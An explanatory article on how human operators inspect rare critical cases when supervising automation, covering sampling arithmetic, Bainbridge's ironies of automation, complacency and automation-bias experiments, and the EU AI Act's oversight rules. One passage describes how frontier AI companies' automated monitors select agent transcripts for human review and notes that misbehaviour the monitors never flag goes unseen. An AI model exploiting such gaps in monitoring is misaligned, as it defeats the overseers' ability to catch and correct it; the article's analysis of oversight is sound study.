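# Human inspection of rare critical cases when supervising automated systems

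## Why rare critical cases are hard to inspect

Most automated systems still have a person in charge, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a radiologist reading scans alongside detection software. That person can look at only a small part of what the system does. Situations in which a mistake would do serious harm are usually rare too, so the person may never look at the right moment. By 1950, psychologists were already studying how long people can pay attention to a display on which little happens, and researchers have returned to the question with each new kind of automation.

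Suppose a company runs driverless delivery vans in a town, and one employee supervises 20 of them from a control room. The employee watches their camera feeds and can stop any van or override its route. A person who supervises an automated system and can check it or step in is an *operator*. On most trips nothing dangerous happens, but occasionally a child steps out between two parked cars. This is a *critical case*, a situation in which a wrong action by the system would do serious harm. It counts as critical even if the van brakes in time. The operator needs to know how the van behaves in such cases, and studying only the failures would mean waiting for an injury to learn anything.

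*Inspection* means deliberately looking at what the system did, is doing or would do, to judge it. Nobody can inspect everything, so the operator has to choose which displays, decisions or situations to look at, and how often. That choice is *sampling*. *Under-sampling* means inspecting a kind of case less often than a stated standard requires. One possible standard is the inspection rate that minimises expected loss, which is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. Saying that an operator looked too seldom has no clear meaning without such a standard.

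### Watching, checking and examining in advance

Oversight covers several jobs that make different demands on the operator. One is watching the vans live while they are on the road. The operator has little time and cannot call up a critical case or replay it before deciding what to do. If the operator has 20 screens and no alarm, and looks from one screen to another at random, they will be looking at the right van in about one critical case out of 20. Operators can also monitor an automated system less than is warranted, and so miss its failures or catch them late. This is called *automation complacency*, and researchers have produced it in flight simulators.

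Checking a single output is usually slower work. For example, a van's software reports that a bridge is closed and proposes a detour, which the operator accepts or rejects. The operator can *cross-check* the output by comparing it with the underlying evidence, such as footage from a camera on the bridge, before accepting it. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself.

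Relying on automation leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. A *commission error* is acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka illustrates both with an experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, responding to gauges and to points on a map. Some had an automated aid that told them when to respond. On six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

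Students with the aid still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped on ordinary events but did harm on unusual ones, which the overall average does not show. The exact rates do not carry over to a cockpit or a control room, because the participants were undergraduates in a short session and the aid failed far more often than a real safety system should.

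An operator can also examine the system before anyone relies on it, by reading its documentation, running it in a simulator or going through recorded trips. Learning how a system behaves in this way, before supervising it, is called *familiarisation*. An *explanation tool* is an interface that shows why the system acted, or how it would act in situations that the tool or the user selects. In a simulator, the operator can try the same street repeatedly without anyone getting hurt. However, the operator learns only about situations that somebody thought to include.

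None of the three jobs of testing a system before use, watching it run and reviewing its finished outputs can replace the others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why for AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Reviewing finished outputs misses some errors. Testing before use cannot cover every failure, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. The paper concludes that people must also judge agents while they run. That follows only if watching live catches what the other two miss, which is doubtful when the failures are rare.

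### Why the law asks for inspection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers must design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

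These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

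Awareness of a bias may not do much to reduce it. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things a person needs in order to reduce risk: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Their example of failing self-control, which is similar to the delivery vans, is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the work is so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay attentive, a stop button is of little use.

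Article 14 does not specify how many cases, or what share of them, a person must inspect. The number inspected matters a great deal when critical cases are rare.

### The arithmetic of rarity

*Prevalence*, written p, is the share of all cases that are of the kind sought. If the operator picks one recorded trip at random, the chance that it contains no critical case is 1 − p. For n independent picks, these chances multiply, so the probability of seeing no critical case is (1 − p)^n.

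If one trip in 200 contains a critical case, an operator who inspects 20 trips at random has a (199/200)^20, or about 90%, chance of seeing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator would need to inspect about 600 trips. In general, if a fraction p of trips contain a critical case, the required number of inspections n satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

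| Prevalence of critical cases | Chance that 20 random inspections contain none | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 598 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99% | 5,990 |

Seeing one critical case tells the operator little about how the system handles such cases. If the vans go wrong in one critical case out of ten, failures occur in one trip out of 2,000, and the operator needs the number of inspections in the bottom row of the table to have a good chance of seeing a failure. The formula also assumes that the operator recognises every critical case they inspect. An operator who recognises only half of them needs about 1,200 inspections where the table gives 598. Rarity itself makes recognition worse, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*).

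Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse to estimate how common a harm could be when they have seen no cases of it. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n patients suffers a particular harm and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. Sixty trips without a critical case are therefore compatible with a rate as high as one in 20 trips. This is only an upper limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

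Random inspection is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. It argues that a sample is enough to reveal systematic failures of understanding at modest cost. The arithmetic supports this when failure is widespread. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one in 200 would fail, the chance is about 8%.

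### Knowing where to look

An operator with some idea of where the critical cases are can find one with far fewer inspections. Suppose that 10,000 trips include 50 critical cases, and that 40 of these are among the 500 trips that pass a school at closing time. The prevalence in that group is 8%, so 36 random inspections give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the other ten critical cases are scattered among the remaining 9,500 trips, and an operator who inspects only the school trips will never see them.

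Veterinary services use this method to look for disease. They divide a population into groups by the probability of a hazard or the severity of its consequences, according to *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine*, which also notes that random surveys become hard to pay for as prevalence approaches zero. In *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance*, Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues (2011) compared random and risk-based selection for sheep farms in Devon after the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. With random selection, inspectors would have had to test 945 farms on average for a 95% chance of detecting undiscovered infection. They would have needed to test only 184 if they had started with the farms at highest estimated risk.

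That fivefold saving depends on the estimates of risk. Handel and colleagues combined a model of how the disease spread between farms with a model of how likely an infected farm was to escape notice. They fitted the second model to only ten previously undiscovered farms. A model can pick the right farms as long as it ranks them correctly, so the probabilities need not be exact, but ranking doesn't help if every farm carries the same risk.

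AI companies now depend heavily on this kind of targeting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic, where automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week and people review about 50. The paper estimates that people see about 0.0001% or less of what the agents do. Fifty transcripts drawn at random from all that work would reveal very little, so the value of the review depends almost entirely on how well the monitors choose. If the monitors never flag some kind of misbehaviour, reviewers will not see it by this route, however many the company hires.

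Often nobody has the knowledge needed to target inspections well. Devon's inspectors could learn from a finished epidemic, but the operator of a new system has no record of past failures, and one builds up slowly if the system works well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that trainers cannot simulate unknown faults, and that they may not know how the system will behave under a fault they can predict but that has never occurred. Automation can also mask a developing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for it holds the readings steady. The operator then sees no trend until the controller can no longer correct the fault.

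### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Her central argument is that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. The operator's remaining work is therefore rare and hard, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

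Operators who mostly monitor an automated plant can lack the skill, knowledge and awareness of its current state that they need to take over. An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements, and the output goes smoothly to its new level, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner, just when the plant is behaving oddly and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not be able to match. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and manual operators used to arrive a quarter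 to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over in seconds has no time to do this.

A similar problem has recently been found in software development. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Those developers had not learned a skill, whereas Bainbridge's operators lose one they had, but in both cases the person who must check the work is less able to do so.

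When critical cases are rare, operators also struggle to stay attentive. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. She concluded that the monitoring has to be done with automatic alarms, and then asked who would notice when the alarms failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also thought designers should not add artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

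Bainbridge based her argument on examples and other researchers' studies. She ran no experiment for the paper, which leaves open how large these effects are in any given control room. She advised letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them regular simulator practice, with training in general strategies for faults that nobody can foresee. Operators get this practice on the job when alarms sound several times a day, but the employer has to pay for it separately when alarms sound once in two years. She therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

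## Watching an automated engine monitor in flight simulations

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how well people catch an automated system's failures while busy with other work (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Across two experiments, 40 people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, they did the tracking (using a control to keep a moving marker on target) and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They had to notice any malfunctions it missed.

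The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. This stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine alternated. When monitoring the engine was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

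People missed failures they could otherwise see when they had other tasks to do and the machine's reliability stayed constant. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency. Poor eyesight or badly designed gauges cannot explain the misses, because people saw the failures easily when monitoring was their only task. Tiredness alone cannot explain them either, because the people whose machine alternated between high and low reliability had been working for just as long.

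### Rarer failures and longer experience

Automation that fails several times in half an hour is a poor model of real cockpit equipment, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once. They compared a simple monitoring task, a complex one performed by itself, and the complex one combined with other tasks. When participants had other tasks, more of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. Participants who did only the complex task caught it equally well in both periods.

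Even the simple task produced the same decline as the combined tasks, which fits the older vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. A second task can therefore reduce an operator's attention, and monotony may do so too. Experiments with a single failure yield only one observation per session, a catch or a miss, so researchers need many participants to measure a detection rate with any precision.

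Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, made the automation about as reliable as real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants also performed worse as they gained experience with the system and when the monitoring task was more mentally demanding.

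Participants trusted the system more as its reliability rose, and they monitored it less well. Bailey (2004) adds, in the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall. It is hard to say how much trust itself worsened monitoring. A more reliable system deserves more trust and gives people less practice at finding failures, so trust and missed failures would both rise with reliability even if neither affected the other.

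More practice does not seem to solve the problem. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people who were not pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, and found that high, constant reliability increased complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if the practice consists mostly of watching a system work correctly, which gives an operator good reason to expect that it will keep doing so.

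Temporarily returning the task to the operator has worked better. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two schemes for moving a task between the operator and the automation during a flight, one based on a model of operator performance and the other on the operator's measured performance. Both improved monitoring of the automation. The result supports Bainbridge's advice to give operators regular manual control, although she was more concerned with their skill than with their attention.

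### Why a second task matters

People can read only one small display at a time, so in the simulation every look at the engine gauges took time away from the tracking and fuel tasks. The marker drifted off target within seconds if participants stopped tracking, but usually nothing happened if they ignored the engine gauges, because the automation was dealing with the malfunctions. When monitoring was the only task, looking at the gauges took no time away from other work, which may be why the automation's reliability no longer mattered.

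Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly through attention. They argue that operators who have both manual and automated tasks shift their attention towards the manual ones. Eye-tracking experiments support this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two other groups of researchers moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, where operators could see it more easily, but this did not eliminate complacency.

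The review extends this account to automation bias, which it says also depends on attention and affects novices, experts and teams. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experimenters' instructions to Skitka's students did not prevent it either.

### Are some people more prone to complacency?

If complacency were a stable trait, employers could select operators with less of it. In the early 1990s Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about everyday automation, for example that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave the scale to 40 undergraduates and had them monitor an automated system while doing a tracking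 task and managing fuel by hand. Students who scored above the median on the scale were worse at monitoring than those below it.

However, they were also worse at tracking. If they had simply moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should have been at least as good as other people's. Their scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom. The scale may therefore have picked out people who are inattentive in general.

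Merritt and colleagues argue that the older scale mostly measures trust in particular machines, some of them obsolete, such as video recorders. They wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload and tested them on 475 people online. The items formed two groups, about using automation to reduce workload and about monitoring it. Only the monitoring items predicted how often respondents said they would check an automated system in hypothetical situations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Since respondents reported both their attitudes and their expected behaviour in one survey, the result does not establish that the scale can predict who will miss a real failure.

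### How often should an operator look?

Researchers have often classed operators as complacent because they missed a failure or responded too slowly. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that an operator with several displays must look away from each of them most of the time, so a failure can occur while the operator is rightly looking elsewhere. They argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

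John Senders proposed one such standard in the 1960s, borrowing a theorem from signal processing. If the fastest component of a gauge needle's movement has a frequency of W cycles per second, an observer who looks at regular intervals can reconstruct the whole movement by looking at least 2W times per second. An observer who looks less often could miss the needle swinging out and back between looks. A gauge with W = 0.05, whose fastest component takes 20 seconds per cycle, therefore needs one look every ten seconds.

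Suppose a fault pushes this needle into the danger zone for two seconds before it returns to normal. An operator who glances at the gauge exactly every ten seconds has a 2 in 10 chance of looking during those two seconds, and so will miss 80% of such faults despite following Senders's rule perfectly. The theorem does not apply to such a fault, because it assumes the needle never moves faster than W allows, and a two-second jump is faster than that. To be sure of catching the fault, the operator would have to look at least every two seconds, five times as often as the rule requires, leaving less time for everything else.

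Senders tested his rule on very few people. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a threshold. Their looks per second rose almost linearly with W, with a slope of 2.44, close to the predicted 2. When five high-school students later watched six dials, the slope was only 0.61. The table compares the rule with the line Senders fitted to the six-dial data.

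| Frequency W of the dial (cycles per second) | Looks per second under the 2W rule | Looks per second on Senders's fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

Following the rule for all six dials would take 2.4 looks per second. The students made about 1.8, and they spread them too evenly, looking at the slowest dial about three times as often as necessary and at the fastest about half as often as necessary. One possible reason is that people forget what a slow dial showed and go back to check. Another is that they can see how fast a needle is moving as well as where it is, in which case W looks per second would be enough. That would help explain a slope below 2, but not why the slope differed so much between four dials and six.

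Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar when a needle crossed its threshold. The students divided their looks among the dials almost exactly as Senders's five participants had. They responded to only about half of the crossings within half a second. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%.

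In one video, the slowest dial was in the middle of the top row. The students looked at it about once every four seconds, four times as often as Senders's 2W rule requires, yet they caught only 16% of its crossings. Timing may have been part of the difficulty, since it is hard to judge exactly when a slow needle crosses a line. An experimenter who counted only misses would have judged the students inattentive to this dial, despite how often they looked at it.

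The eye tracker also let the researchers compare each look with the needle's position at the time, which Senders had been unable to do. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its needle was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving needles, so they were not looking at fixed intervals. This is a sensible way to monitor a dial that gives some warning of trouble, but it works less well for the masked faults Bainbridge described, because the operator has no reason to look at the needle until late.

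### Counting the cost of each look

Senders's rule does not account for how serious a failure would be. Jaime Carbonell proposed a model that does, defining each instrument's risk as the severity of exceeding its limit multiplied by the probability that it will. This probability grows with the time since the operator last looked at the instrument. Looking at one instrument leaves the others unwatched for longer, so the best strategy is always to look at the one with the highest current risk.

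A simple calculation shows how this changes the standard for complacency. Suppose that each look at the engine gauges costs c points in lost tracking performance, that failures begin at an average rate of λ per second, and that each costs L points for every second until the operator sees it. If the operator looks every T seconds, a failure waits T/2 seconds on average. The expected loss per second is then

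c/T + λLT/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2c/(λL)). With c = 1, L = 2 and one failure every 100 seconds, the operator should look every ten seconds. If failures are 100 times rarer, the operator should look every 100 seconds.

If an experimenter counts a failure as detected only when the operator sees it within ten seconds, the operator of the unreliable system will detect every failure and the operator of the reliable one will detect one in ten. Both are following the best strategy for their system, so a steep fall in detection as reliability rises does not by itself show complacency. But the calculation assumes that operators know the failure rate and the costs, which people in a short experiment have little chance to learn.

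Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a cost model for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied it to previously reported data. Unlike in the simple calculation above, the best sampling strategy in their model did not depend on the automation's reliability. Measured against that strategy, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability had monitored in a more "expensive" way. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson concluded was inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor performance.

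Their finding is compatible with both positions. The participants did fall short of the optimal strategy, which is what Moray and Inagaki had asked critics of operators to show. But people can fall short by looking too often as well as too rarely, and people who were growing complacent should have moved further from the optimum as the session went on. The result also depends on the cost function. A person who watches reliable automation less often will be rated worse under a model whose best strategy stays the same regardless of reliability than under one whose best strategy changes with it.

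Parasuraman and Manzey accepted in their review that complacency has to be judged against a standard. According to Merritt and colleagues, the review defined complacency by three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey also acknowledged that it may be rational to give priority to the manual tasks, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. This shift of attention can delay or prevent the discovery of an error even when it is reasonable.

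The third condition is awkward because an operator who never looks at the gauges would not count as complacent until something went wrong. Merritt and colleagues object to inferring complacency only from errors, because this partly defines complacency by its presumed result. Measuring where operators look avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide how often they should look.

How an employer should respond to missed failures depends on why operators miss them. If operators check the automation less often than they should, training or closer supervision might help. If they already divide their attention as well as anyone could, blaming them will not help, and the employer has to give them fewer tasks or better alarms.

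### Predicting where people will look

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed SEEV, a model that predicts where people will look, whether or not they should look there. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much a display stands out from its surroundings. Effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks something is to happen there, and value is how much it matters to notice it. The model usually weights each term, then adds salience, expectancy and value and subtracts effort.

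This example applies the model to the flight simulation, using invented ratings from 0 to 3 and equal weights. Each display's share of the operator's looks is its score divided by the total for all displays.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 54% |
| Fuel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 31% |
| Engine gauges | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 15% |

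The engine gauges get the fewest looks even though they have the highest value. If looks depended on value alone, the gauges would get 43% of them. The automation has been handling the malfunctions, so the operator expects nothing to happen on the gauges, and they are also the furthest away. Moving them next to the tracking display would cut effort to 0 but raise their share to only 27%. Putting the monitoring display in the centre of the screen reduced effort but did not raise expectancy, which may be why it did not eliminate complacency.

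Expectancy is the hardest term to correct. In an expected-loss calculation, a failure that happens once in 10,000 hours can still justify regular checks if it would be disastrous. But an operator who has watched for 500 hours without seeing a failure cannot tell this rate from zero by experience, and each uneventful check gives them another reason to stop checking.

Eisma and colleagues' experiment supports part of the model. The students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times per second when it was in the top middle position and 0.43 times per second when it was in a corner. They looked at the slowest dial 0.25 times per second in the middle and 0.13 times per second in a corner, so a difference of about ten degrees in its position nearly doubled how often they looked at it. The effect on performance was much smaller. The students caught 53% of crossings in the easiest arrangement and 48%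 in the hardest.

The experiment did not test the effect of value, because all six dials mattered equally. Value is also difficult to separate from expectancy in a real cockpit. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Paul Fitts and colleagues used the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later pointed out that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest, but nobody could check because Fitts had not recorded the readings. If Moray was right, a designer who puts the instruments that pilots look at most in the center may move a vital instrument that changes slowly to the edge.

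Bairy and Fränzle later used SEEV in *Efficiently Explained* to model an automated vehicle that explains its actions only when doing so would reduce the passenger's mental workload. They note that passengers who get no explanation may scan the surroundings for the reason behind an unfamiliar manoeuvre. Their model treats this scanning as a burden to minimise, which is reasonable for a passenger. For an operator supervising the vehicle, the same scanning is a form of inspection, and reducing it could make a rare failure easier to miss.

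## Cross-checking an automated fault diagnosis in a simulated life-support system

In the flight simulations, researchers could see that someone had missed an engine failure, but they could not easily say how often that person should have looked. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology chose a task in which a proper check requires a specific set of readings, so they could count how many of them each person took. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Its five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits, and run without help until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks.

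When a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, for example that an oxygen valve is leaking. The operator picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator usually has to control the damaged subsystem by hand. If they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and they have to continue the manual work until they order the right one. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon as soon as it appears, so checking a diagnosis takes time away from other work.

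The aid is occasionally wrong. The operator can check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of each subsystem's recent history, but each of these appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, identified which readings an operator must open to verify each diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis takes two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for moderately complex ones. For the hardest faults, two readings still leave two possible diagnoses, and the operator has to make two adjustments to the system to tell them apart.

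The score for a check is the share of these necessary steps that the operator completes between the alarm and the first repair order. An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. The score measures inspection directly on every fault, whether or not the aid is right. It also provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. The standard does not account for whether a complete check was worth the time, and opening a reading does not prove that the operator understood it.

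### Training people with failures

The Berlin researchers Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) warned all their participants that the aid could fail and told them to check it. To test whether experience adds anything to such a warning, they also exposed some participants to rare wrong diagnoses during training. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without verifying them properly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, which is a commission error. Few of those who had opened all the necessary readings made this error.

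The experiment had 24 participants, so 21% is five people. That is enough to link poor checking with errors, but too few to establish that the training prevented any. Even if the training made no difference, five errors would split four to one or more unevenly between two equal groups nearly a third of the time by chance.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried the same approach with a different failure. They recruited 24 students and analysed the results of 23. During training, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults for one group, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure the students noticed. The other group received only the warning. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth or thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

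Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely when nothing seemed wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. At the first silent fault, 18% of the trained group made an omission error, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the second, the rates were 18% and 22%. The warned students therefore seem to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from training. However, most of the warned students had already overlooked a fault by then, and in a real plant that fault might have caused an accident.

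The training did not improve how participants checked the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. In a 2006 experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the reverse. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no diagnosis.

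This makes sense because an aid that misses a leak gives the operator a reason to doubt its alarms, but no particular reason to doubt its diagnoses of the leaks it finds. Bahner and colleagues consider this distinction desirable because it lets people match their trust to the reliability of each function. They conclude that training has to include failures of every automated function. In the delivery-van example, a trainee who has seen the software fail to detect a pedestrian may still accept its detours without looking at the bridge camera.

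Trainers can follow this advice only for failures they know about. The Berlin experiments used the easiest case, in which the failure at the end was of the same type as the failure in training. They did not test whether practising with several kinds of failure makes people more careful about a kind they have never seen.

The findings only partly support the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training did not eliminate the bias, since some trained students still made errors, but a fall in omission errors from 80% to 18% is a large improvement. The evidence against relying on instructions is much stronger, because students often overlooked the first silent fault even though they had received an explicit warning that same day.

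### How long the effect of a failure lasts

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how a single failure affects operators' trust in the automation and how much they check its diagnoses. They expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust, leading operators to check less and, when nothing went wrong, to check less still. They expected a failure to have the opposite effect.

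To test this, they had 88 engineering students work with the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly, and every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. Trust changed much as the researchers had expected. It rose while the aid was performing well, dropped sharply after a failure, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

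Checking was more stable. In the longer sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Neither figure fell significantly over time. Manzey and colleagues found a similar pattern among 56 other students, who gradually stopped opening readings that were merely helpful but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The students had apparently learned to check more efficiently rather than become careless.

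The difference between 97.4% and 92.0% matters more than it seems, because a single skipped reading can be the one that would have contradicted the diagnosis. If every diagnosis needed three readings and students skipped readings at random, the first group would have fully checked about 92% of diagnoses and the second about 78%.

This table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

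| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All students | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The early failure significantly reduced commission errors, from 20% to 5%, but nearly all of the reduction came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the number of students who made the error differed by only one between the two groups. The students with an early failure were still checking more at that point, but the error counts provide little evidence of protection after two hours, and none about whether any protection would last through months of reliable service.

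The trust ratings suggest that artificial failures do reduce trust, as Bainbridge feared, but only temporarily. Putting the failures into training avoids most of the problem, because nobody depends on the aid then. However, employers may have to repeat the training before its effect wears off, and the Berlin experiments were too short to show how often they would need to do so.

### Looking without taking in

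The click records show whether people followed wrong advice because they had not looked at the evidence, or looked at it and followed the advice anyway.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, skipped some of the readings needed | Of these, opened all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training | 74% of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Aids with different degrees of automation | 43% of 42 | 39% | 61% |
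| Early failure | 13% of 88 | 55% | 45% |

The share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis varied greatly between experiments, even though they all used versions of the same simulation, so none of these figures is a general rate of automation bias. But in each experiment, some people opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis and still accepted it, although the readings contradicted it.

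The middle row comes from the experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom had an aid. The other 14 diagnosed every fault without one, and 13 of them got this one right, so the fault was not unusually hard. Of the 18 students who followed the aid, 11 had opened every necessary reading. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the error spent longer on the readings when they contradicted the aid, while those who followed it took no longer than usual. The two groups had spent similar times on earlier faults, when the aid was right.

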